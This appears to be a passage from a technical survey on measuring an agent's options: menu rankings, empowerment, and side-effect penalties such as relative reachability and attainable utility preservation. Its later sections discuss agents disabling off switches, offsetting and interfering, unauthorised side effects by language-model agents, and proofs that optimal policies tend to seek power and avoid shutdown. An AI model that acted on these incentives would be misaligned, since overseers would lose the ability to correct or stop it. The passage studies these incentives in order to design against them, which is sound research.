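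- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which offers more freedom.

The argument builds menus up one item at a time. $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ rank equally by the first axiom, so $\{x,z\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ rank equally by the third. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same length rank equally. $\{x,y\}$ ranks above $\{x\}$ by the second axiom, so $\{x,y,z\}$ ranks above $\{x,z\}$ by the third, and so on for longer menus. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting rule naive.

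The obvious problem with counting options is that near-duplicates count as much as distinct options. Suppose a commuter can take a red bus, a blue bus that runs at the same time along the same route, or a train. Counting ranks having the two buses equal to having the blue bus and the train. This result comes from the third axiom, which treats the blue bus as an equally good addition to the red bus and to the train.

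Economists who accept this objection have proposed ranking menus by diversity, based on a judgement of how alike the items are. A second bus then adds little to the first. But diversity can conflict with number. A thermostat that offers 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees has more settings but a smaller range than one that offers only 10 and 30. It is not clear which gives the user more freedom. Someone also has to judge how alike the items are, and the answer depends on what the person choosing wants. The two buses are alike for getting to work, but not for a child who wants to ride a blue one.

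Kreps's formula handles duplicates without a separate measure of similarity. The blue bus adds nothing to a menu that already has the red one if the commuter would never prefer it under any taste they might have. Counting options is a special case of the formula, since an agent that simply likes longer menus, described by Dekel and colleagues, satisfies Kreps's axioms. The formula can represent this agent with one possible taste for each item, under which the agent wants only that item, though few agents are like this.

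The safe example shows that counting options can badly misjudge a menu's value. With the note intact, the agent can read it or dial any of a thousand codes. Burning the note unread removes only one of these thousand or so moves, but reduces the menu's value from 3 to 0.003.

### Does expected utility already include flexibility?

A decision analyst may doubt that flexibility needs a measure of its own. Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, turned this doubt into a theorem. They define the brittleness of an act $d$ as the amount by which it is expected to fall short of whatever would have been best, once the uncertain facts $X$ are known:

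$$E\big[\max_{d'}v(d',X)-v(d,X)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every act, so the least brittle act is the one with the highest $E[v(d,X)]$. This is the act an expected-utility maximiser would choose anyway.

To get a measure that adds something, they ask how an act fares as the agent's beliefs change. Their example is a party that the host can hold in any of three places.

| | Sun | Rain |
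|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 |
| Porch | 90 | 20 |
| Indoors | 40 | 50 |

The host thinks the chance of sun is 0.8, so outdoors is best, with an expected payoff of 80 against 76 for the porch. Chávez and Shachter calculate how far each place's expected payoff falls short of the best place's, averaged over all probabilities of sun from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The average shortfall is about 7.3 for the porch, 12.3 for outdoors and 17.3 for indoors, so they call the porch the most flexible choice.

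Their theorem also applies to this measure. Expected payoffs are linear in the probability of sun, so averaging over all probabilities gives the same ranking as a fixed probability of one half. The porch ranks first because it is the best choice for someone who considers sun and rain equally likely, even though this host has an opinion about the weather.

Their measure for two-stage decisions is closer to option value. Suppose the chance of sun is 0.7, and a host who chooses the porch can later buy a forecast for 1 and move the party for 5. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, this plan is worth about 73, while committing to the garden at once is worth 70. Flexibility is therefore worth about 3. An ordinary expected utility calculation includes this value without a separate measure of flexibility, because the model already contains the forecast and the chance to move.

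Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, reply that decision analysis includes flexibility only if the model is complete, and that people worry about flexibility precisely because their models are not. They compensate by magnifying the uncertainty that the model does contain. Suppose the agent has constant risk aversion $r>0$. The sure sum it considers as good as an uncertain payoff $X$ is

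$$CE(X\mid r)=-\tfrac1r\ln E\big[e^{-rX}\big].$$

Multiplying all payoffs by $k$ affects the agent's choices in the same way as multiplying its risk aversion $r$ by $k$. Shachter and Mandelbaum call $X$ more flexible than $Y$ if its certain equivalent is at least as high, $CE(X\mid kr)\ge CE(Y\mid kr)$, for every $k$ above some level. For example, with $r=0.1$, a plan with normally distributed payoffs of mean 10 and variance 8 has a certain equivalent of $10-0.4k$, and one with mean 9 and variance 2 has $9-0.1k$. The first plan is better in the original model, where $k=1$, but the second is better for every $k$ above $3\tfrac13$, so it counts as more flexible.

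This order ranks plans higher if they hold up whatever happens, which Shachter and Mandelbaum call robust flexibility, or if they let the agent react to news, which they call adaptive. As $k$ grows, a plan's certain equivalent falls towards its worst possible payoff. The worst payoff from leaving the note is 0, since the agent may turn out not to need the safe, and the worst payoff from burning it is 2. Oddly, burning the note unread therefore counts as more flexible than keeping it. The ranking here reflects how safe the payoff is but not the loss of the choice.

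Shachter and Mandelbaum admit that their assumptions are hard to justify and suggest that the measure may be most useful for prompting new alternatives. It does better in that role. For example, reading the note before burning it ranks at least as high as burning it unread at every $k$, which would prompt an agent to consider reading it first.

### Wants that nobody has listed

Chávez and Shachter distinguish uncertainties an agent has already listed from events it hasn't thought to ask about. For example, a clairvoyant could tell a gambler how the next coin will land, because the gambler has already asked that question. Only a psychic, asked whether anything strange will happen, could warn that the opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air. They think an agent can't feasibly plan for every event of the second kind, but hope that plans that cope well with the listed uncertainties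 will also cope with others.

Kreps reinterpreted his axioms in 1992 as another way to handle unlisted events. An agent may know that its list of possible situations is incomplete without being able to say what is missing, as when someone keeps savings without a particular emergency in mind. It can still rank menus, and if the ranking satisfies the axioms, the formula supplies a set of possible tastes that the agent never had to write down. Nehring (1999) likewise treats a preference for flexibility as a sign of implicit uncertainty about contingencies the agent expects but has not foreseen. This approach replaces unknown events with their possible effects on what the agent will want.

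This answers part of the objection, because flexibility can be worth giving something up for even when no model of events explains why. But the formula still describes an agent that maximises expected utility, with tastes in place of events, so the decision analyst can claim it as another example. Dekel and colleagues also question whether anything that matters to an agent is really unforeseen if the agent foresees all its possible later payoffs. They leave open whether the agent has a list of these payoffs in mind or only acts as if it did.

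For an agent choosing a plan, the order of explanation matters more than this dispute. Kreps starts from a ranking of menus and derives the tastes, so the theorem can't help an agent that doesn't yet have a ranking. Even without any tastes to work from, the agent can conclude from the first axiom that tomorrow's menu is at least as good with the note as without it, but not whether the difference is worth giving up a warm room tonight. To judge that, the agent must decide how much weight to give to wants it cannot name, and the axioms allow almost any weight.

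## Options measured by how much an agent's actions can change

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions can transmit to its later observations. Their advice to an agent is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In the board game Othello, for example, it helps to have many moves available, whatever the player plans to do with them. They saw the same pattern in a bacterium's supply of sugar, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and a person's bank balance, and proposed empowerment as a single measure for all these cases. It can be computed without a list of tastes or a ranking of menus.

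Information theory can account for several moves having the same result and for one move having different results on different occasions. Counting the available moves would be simpler, but it would account for neither.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose someone presses "on" or "off" to control a lamp in another room, where a friend will look at it. Before looking, the friend is uncertain about the lamp's state, $Y$. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. It is 1 bit if the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and 0 if the friend already knows which.

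Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and an observation $Y$,

$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once we know which button the person pressed. If the lamp always obeys and the person presses each button half the time, this is $1-0=1$ bit. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

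Mutual information also depends on how the person uses the buttons. Someone who always presses "on" transmits no information, even though they could have turned the lamp off. Channel capacity avoids this because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing between the buttons can produce.

Empowerment is the capacity of a channel in which the agent sends a message to itself. Let $A^n$ be its next $n$ actions and $Y_n$ what it observes after them. Its $n$-step empowerment in state $s$ is

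$$\mathcal E_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;Y_n\mid s).$$

The maximum is over probability distributions on action sequences. These distributions serve only to score the state, and the agent need not act on them.

In a deterministic world, the actions determine the observation, so $H(Y_n\mid A^n)=0$ and the mutual information equals $H(Y_n)$. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by choosing suitable probabilities for its actions. With $k$ distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 k$. A person with an unused match can have either an unused or a burning match one step later, so empowerment is 1 bit. Once the match is burning, only one outcome remains, so empowerment is 0 bits.

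*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) points out that empowerment is zero in a terminal state, where every action has the same result. An agent that maintains its empowerment will therefore avoid getting permanently stuck, even if nobody has given it a goal.

However, empowerment measures only how much an agent can change in total, so it can stay the same even when the agent loses options. For example, a driver who takes a one-way road from one village to another may lose access to every destination they could reach before and gain access to as many new ones, which would leave their empowerment unchanged.

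### A box on a grid

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid. At each step the agent can move to one of the four adjacent cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. They then added a box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether its sensor reported the box's position.

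| Five-step empowerment, in bits | Box cannot move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports only the agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Sensor also reports the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment is slightly lower near it, whether or not the agent can see it. A box that the agent can both push and see raises empowerment nearby. At the best position, the agent can produce about 220 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't affect empowerment.

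The approach was attractive mainly because nobody had to specify that the box was worth attention. In a second test, on a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. The researchers knew the rules of these toy worlds completely, so the results don't show how well an agent could make the same calculations in a world it has to learn about.

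### The burnt note in bits

In the safe example, suppose the only observation that counts is whether the safe ends up open, left closed or locked out tomorrow. If the code is 482, the agent can open the safe by dialing 482, leave it closed by not dialing, or lock it out by dialing something else. With these three outcomes, empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Neither fire changes this, because the calculation uses the true code, whether or not the agent knows it.

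An agent that has burned the note unread has to average over a thousand possible codes. As far as it can tell, dialling any code opens the safe with probability 0.001 and locks it with probability 0.999, while leaving the dial alone always keeps the safe closed. It therefore has only two kinds of action with different effects. These never lead to the same final state, so empowerment is exactly 1 bit. Burning the note has lowered empowerment by 0.58 bits, but only if we compute it from the agent's beliefs.

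Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state the general rule in *Empowerment — An Introduction* that empowerment computed with no knowledge of the state is never higher than the average for an agent with partial knowledge, which is never higher than the average for an agent with full knowledge. An agent that reads the note and burns it has 1.58 bits of empowerment if it remembers the code and 1 bit if it forgets, for an average of $1+0.58m$, where $m$ is the probability that it remembers. If that probability is 99 percent, the agent expects to lose less than 0.01 bits.

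The $n$-step formula also gives no value to an unread note, because it is "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. A plan to read the note and then dial 482 is therefore no better than a plan to dial 482 straight away. In the closed-loop version, later actions may depend on earlier observations, so the agent can read the note and dial the code, read it and dial a wrong code, or leave the safe alone.

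| Plan for tonight | Computed from the true code | From beliefs, open-loop | From beliefs, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the note alone | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Burn it unread | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Read it, then burn it | 1.58 | $1+0.58m$ | $1+0.58m$ |

Salge and colleagues expected the open-loop and closed-loop versions to differ little in most scenarios. They differ here because the note is useful only to an agent that can act on what it reads.

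### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, computed empowerment from an agent's beliefs. Their simulated agent lives on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in opposite corners, and has to visit a source to learn whether it holds food. With a horizon of five steps, the agent stayed near one source. The other was eight steps away, but they did not try a ten-step horizon because it would take too much computation. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. Their formula is also open-loop, meaning that it considers only action sequences fixed in advance. An unread note would therefore not raise the agent's empowerment, because the agent could not change its later actions after reading it.

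Effective empowerment takes less computation to measure because it is the mutual information under the agent's actual policy, not the maximum over all policies. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it from records of what agents did and which states followed, which extends the measure to agents that act through text. But an agent that always leaves the dial alone has zero effective empowerment even if it knows the code, so a low value doesn't mean the agent has lost an option.

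*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) simplifies further, using the fact that an action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. If a language model can easily predict what a person will write next, that text has low entropy, and writing it gives the person little influence over the future. The method trains an assistant to suggest such text. High entropy does not guarantee influence, however, since a choice between two synonyms may be unpredictable and still change nothing.

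Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) returned to the maximum in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, which presents the first method to estimate it from existing recordings alone. The method starts with 50 "skills", each a different way of acting. It learns from single recorded steps where each skill would lead, and it adjusts the skills to make their futures as easy to tell apart as possible. The estimate is the resulting mutual information between skill and future.

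For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the estimate was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. When the robot had a ball, the estimate rose as it approached the ball and dropped sharply when it kicked the ball away. In another maze, the estimate fell sharply at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random place. Garg and colleagues then rewarded learning agents for reaching states with high estimates. These agents did better than a standard learning method in five of nine combinations of task and data, and no worse in the others.

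The exact value cannot be computed in such continuous worlds, so they could judge the estimates only by whether the maps looked right. With 50 skills, the estimate also cannot exceed $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, however many options the agent has.

Agents that use these estimates usually choose their actions from one distribution and score each state using imagined actions from another. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) proposes using a single distribution for both.

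### How far ahead to look

Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a locked room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, provided the walls are more than a step away. The measure ignores any loss of options beyond the horizon. Empowerment over a short horizon can also fall when the agent has not permanently lost any options. For example, walking into a corner of the maze lowers five-step empowerment, although the agent can walk out again.

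A very long horizon has the opposite effect. If the agent can get from any cell of the maze to any other in the time allowed, empowerment is $\log_2 100$ everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. This is a serious problem when empowerment is used to guide behaviour. It matters less in a test for lost options, since an agent that can still reach every cell has lost no options.

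Salge and colleagues describe one way to extend the horizon without examining every action sequence. The agent keeps a few short sequences that lead to the most distinct outcomes, then repeats the search from the end of each. Garg and colleagues avoid a cut-off by giving later moments gradually less weight. Someone still has to choose how quickly the weight declines, and a slower decline makes later losses count for more.

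### What the agent observes

The safe example gave sensible results partly because the sensor reported so little. Suppose the agent also observes which code is on the dial. It can then produce 1,001 distinguishable outcomes by dialling any of a thousand codes or none, so its empowerment is about 9.97 bits. This figure is the same whether or not the agent knows the right code, so burning the note unread no longer lowers its empowerment. Adding a sensor can never lower empowerment, but it can prevent the measure from showing a loss, as it does here.

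Klyubin and colleagues would reply that the agent's body determines its sensors, so nobody has to decide which changes count. That is plausible for a bacterium, but a robot's designer chooses what it can sense and which readings enter the calculation. Salge and colleagues treat this choice as useful. For example, a designer who wants an agent to focus on movement can compute empowerment from its location alone.

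In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend empowerment to groups by treating the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. They use a matrix to specify explicitly which parts of the future state each agent tries to control. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that the effects of small actions are proportional to the size of those actions.

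When each of 125 simulated flocking agents maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach stayed together and aligned. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensors matters. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensors.

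### Differences that do not matter

Even with well-chosen sensors, an agent may be able to produce many distinct outcomes that are useless to it. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this from the start, giving the example of an animal that lives in the dark and gains empowerment from being able to make a flash it can see, whether or not the flash is useful. Similarly, an agent that has burned the note unread keeps 1 bit of empowerment because it can either leave the safe closed or lock it permanently, but neither option helps if it needs the contents.

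Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that the problem can be arbitrarily large. In their example, which lasts three steps, a robot can either give a person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or let the person reach any one of four goals. With the board, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one switch or none), which gives $3\log_2 8=9$ bits of empowerment. With real help, the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible courses of events and $\log_2 13\approx 3.70$ bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore provide the board, and adding switches widens the gap without limit.

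Their remedy is to measure power over goals. For each goal $g$ on a list, let $C_g$ be the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. The measure, which Heitzig developed with Potham, is

$$\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},\qquad \zeta\ge 1,$$

where a larger $\zeta$ gives relatively more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Real help scores $\log_2 4=2$ bits, while the board scores minus infinity because every $C_g$ is zero. The price is that someone has to list the goals, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

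Low empowerment can still show that an agent cannot be sure of attaining every goal in a set, though high empowerment does not guarantee that it can attain any particular one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a lower bound on empowerment which implies that an agent sure of attaining whichever of $N$ mutually exclusive goals it pursues has at least $\log_2 N$ bits. The agent that burned the note unread has 1 bit, less than $\log_2 3$, so there is at least one final state of the safe that it cannot be sure of bringing about.

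## Options measured by what stays attainable

When a driver on a one-way road loses some destinations but gains as many new ones, empowerment doesn't reflect the loss. A measure must compare the destinations one by one to detect it. Computer scientists have built such measures for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

A program of this kind may damage anything its reward leaves out. If a robot gets a reward only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. Its designers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty. At each step the agent receives

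$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This is more flexible than a ban. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward is large enough, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

### Relative reachability

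Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps an agent with strategy $\pi$ needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. If $\gamma=0.9$ and $y$ is three steps away for certain, it is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

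$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

Gains count as zero, so they can't make up for losses, and the driver on the one-way road gets a penalty.

A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would reach its maximum at the first irreversible act, so the agent would have no reason to stop at one broken vase rather than a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. The agent can't restore the exact original state after either push, so a reversibility penalty is the same for both and gives it no reason to take the longer path. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because it puts many more states out of reach, and so gives the agent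 a reason to take the longer path.

### Scores on other goals

What matters about a situation may not be which states the agent can reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a list of auxiliary goals instead, each with its own reward function. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best total score the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on. If $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

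$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

They divide this by the total score available after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, then multiply by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the task reward. The method is called attainable utility preservation. They hope that an agent which keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will also preserve its ability to achieve the goal they should have given it, even if that goal isn't on the list.

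The absolute value makes the penalty two-sided, so it counts gains in attainable score as well as losses. Counting gains helps discourage the agent from resisting shutdown, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better able to do the right thing. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct its reward. If the agent disables the off switch, it can score more on almost every goal than it could if it were off. A penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage this.

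Even a two-sided penalty may be too small if it is calculated only one step ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives it 1 point for every step it stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the formula compares this with waiting one step and then disabling it, a difference of 1. The difference from being switched off is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with their discount of 0.996. The agent therefore has to compare what would happen over several steps.

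Two-sidedness has a price. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every difference can also hinder an agent from making changes that people want.

### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives. The following example simplifies two environments from Krakovna and colleagues to keep the calculation short. An object on a conveyor belt reaches the end at the next step unless the agent takes it off. The agent can also put it back on the belt. If the object is a vase, it breaks at the end, and if it is sushi, a diner eats it. In either case, the agent can't recover it.

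The object has three states: on the belt, off the belt, and gone. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that has taken the object off has reachability 1 for "off", 0.9 for "on" and 0.81 for "gone". Once the object is gone, only that state remains reachable. The table gives the one-sided penalty for each step the agent spends in a state.

| Baseline | Off the belt | On the belt | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.063 | 0 | 0.633 |
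| Inaction from the start | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0 |

With the starting state as baseline, the agent is penalized 0.633 per step if it lets the object reach the end, so it will take the object off the belt even if this isn't part of its task. This is desirable for the vase, but the agent will also take the diner's food. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and it arises whenever something irreversible would have happened without the agent.

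The second baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Here the object would be gone, so leaving the sushi alone incurs no penalty. But if the agent gets a single reward for rescuing the vase, it then incurs a penalty of 0.063 at every step, because the broken vase of the baseline is now two steps away. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back and letting it break, which is called offsetting. With $\gamma=1$, the one-sided penalty no longer causes offsetting, since the agent could still break the vase at any time and so has lost no reachable states. A two-sided penalty still does, because the rescue has made two more states reachable.

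Turner and colleagues introduced the third baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Taking the vase off incurs a single penalty of 0.063, and leaving it off adds no further penalty. Putting it back incurs a penalty of 0.033, so the agent has no reason to do so.

However, that is a very small penalty for breaking a vase. By the time the vase falls, it would have fallen anyway, so the agent receives no further penalty. To fix this, we can compare what would follow if the agent did nothing from each of the two states onward. If each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, this raises the penalty for putting the vase back from 0.033 to 0.57.

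Looking ahead doesn't handle every delayed effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that looks ahead is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it means to close it. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no incentive to close it. A baseline of inaction from the start does give it an incentive, because the vase stays intact in that baseline.

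For this reason they recommend returning to the baseline of inaction from the start, although it permits offsetting. Some offsetting is desirable, such as closing the door. To prevent the undesirable kind, they suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, rather than for the act of rescuing it. In the belt example, any such reward above 0.063 per step would be enough.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing will crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car removes no options. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then someone has to define the right baseline for each task.

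### Rewards for future tasks

The 2020 paper also gives the penalty a simpler justification. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same surroundings. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete a future task, which it doesn't yet know. If $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$ and $N_i(s)$ the number of steps needed to complete it from $s$, this reward is proportional to

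$$\sum_i F(i)\,E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

In this form it encourages interference, since a future task might involve the diner's sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing and starts the same future task from the baseline state $s'$. The first agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal, so $N_i(s)$ becomes $\max(N_i(s),N_i(s'))$. The first agent can therefore lose reward by being slower than the second but can't gain any by being faster.

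In a deterministic world, the extra reward creates the same incentives as one-sided relative reachability with inaction from the start as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that doing nothing is optimal in such a world for an agent without a task, so the extra reward gives it no reason to interfere.

Chance complicates the proof. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10 percent of visits. The agent should neither stop the visitor on those visits nor break the vase itself on the others. To avoid both, it must compare its own effects with what would have happened on that particular visit, not with an average. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulation.

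### Tests in small worlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are simulated rooms of a few squares. In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on the sushi, vase and box problems for 10,000 rounds with 20 random seeds. Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility came close to the best possible score on all three problems when the baseline was inaction from the last step, but they took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. For each penalty, however, the experimenters chose the $\beta$ that worked best according to a score hidden from the agent, and a designer who already had such a score wouldn't need the penalty.

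In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random and changed one design choice at a time.

| Version of the penalty | Worlds in which the agent failed |
|---|---|
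| Two-sided, inaction from the last step | None |
| One-sided, inaction from the last step | Off switch |
| Two-sided, starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Two-sided, inaction from the start | Vase |
| Relative reachability (one-sided, inaction from the start) | Off switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the first row's baseline and two-sided penalty. The results therefore support those two choices more than the choice of goals over states. More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If attainable scores on different goals were unrelated, the agent would have needed far more goals before one happened to resemble "don't trap the crate".

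In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility trapped both, because collecting a coin is irreversible and had already lost it the reward. An agent with the future-task reward trapped neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation of the future-task reward ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the reward still trapped about one box per round, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

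### A larger world with living patterns

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds an agent, walls, crates and sources of new cells. A small disturbance can change patterns in complicated ways, and a level has billions of possible states.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave agents tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on green cells, and they scored side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from those that would have formed without the agent. Because random goals over so many states would have been too hard to learn, they trained a network to compress pictures of the game into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward.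 The agents trained for five million steps, or six million on one task.

| Task | Reward, compared with the same learner without a penalty | Side effects, compared with the same learner |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near sources of new cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks, and on two of them the agent also collected more reward. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in further runs of the first task with the same settings, side effects fell only to just over half. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels, except in some of the further runs.

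A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value, prevented more side effects on the two tasks where the auxiliary reward did worst. It failed near the sources of new cells, where the world changes by itself, and the agent usually earned no reward there. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which was unexpected given the gridworld results. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal can represent many because destroying a pattern lowers attainable scores on most goals at once, but they leave the question open.

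### Recent uses

Researchers have since reused parts of these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with doing nothing at the last step, but penalises only negative effects. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that don't observe the whole state, and ranks it fourth of five objectives, below obedience and above the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty of the same form to language-model agents, but replaces attainable scores with ratings from weaker overseers. This avoids computing the best possible score on every auxiliary goal, but the penalty then measures lost options only if the overseers' ratings do.

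Side effects remain common in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of all runs and 12.8 percent of runs that achieved the user's goal. The test checks what the user authorised rather than which options remain, so an agent could fail it by making an unauthorised but reversible edit and pass it after permanently deleting a file as instructed.

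### The agent's own power

All the attainability measures above count what the agent itself could still do. An agent that protects its own options also protects its own power, possibly at other people's expense. For example, the agent that takes the diner's sushi keeps an option for itself by removing one from the diner.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the link between options and power precise. They define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best attainable value over a distribution $D$ of reward functions:

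$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R$ is the best total discounted reward from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, POWER is $1/2$, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is $2/3$, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With $k$ places to settle, POWER approaches $k/(k+1)$ for a patient agent, so each further option adds less.

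Their theorems concern what is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose going left leads to one final state, and going right leads to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and the best state is on the right in four of them. The general proof uses the same symmetry. Swapping the left state's reward with that of a matching state on the right turns any assignment that favours the left into one that favours the right.

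The same argument applies to shutdown if being switched off is one of the final states. For most assignments of rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the other final states afterwards.

### What optimal agents leave open

The theorems don't predict what any particular agent will do. They count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, but designers try to pick a good one. They also cover only optimal strategies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes, and Turner and colleagues note that learned strategies are rarely optimal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals an agent learns in training, while Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained agents optimise.

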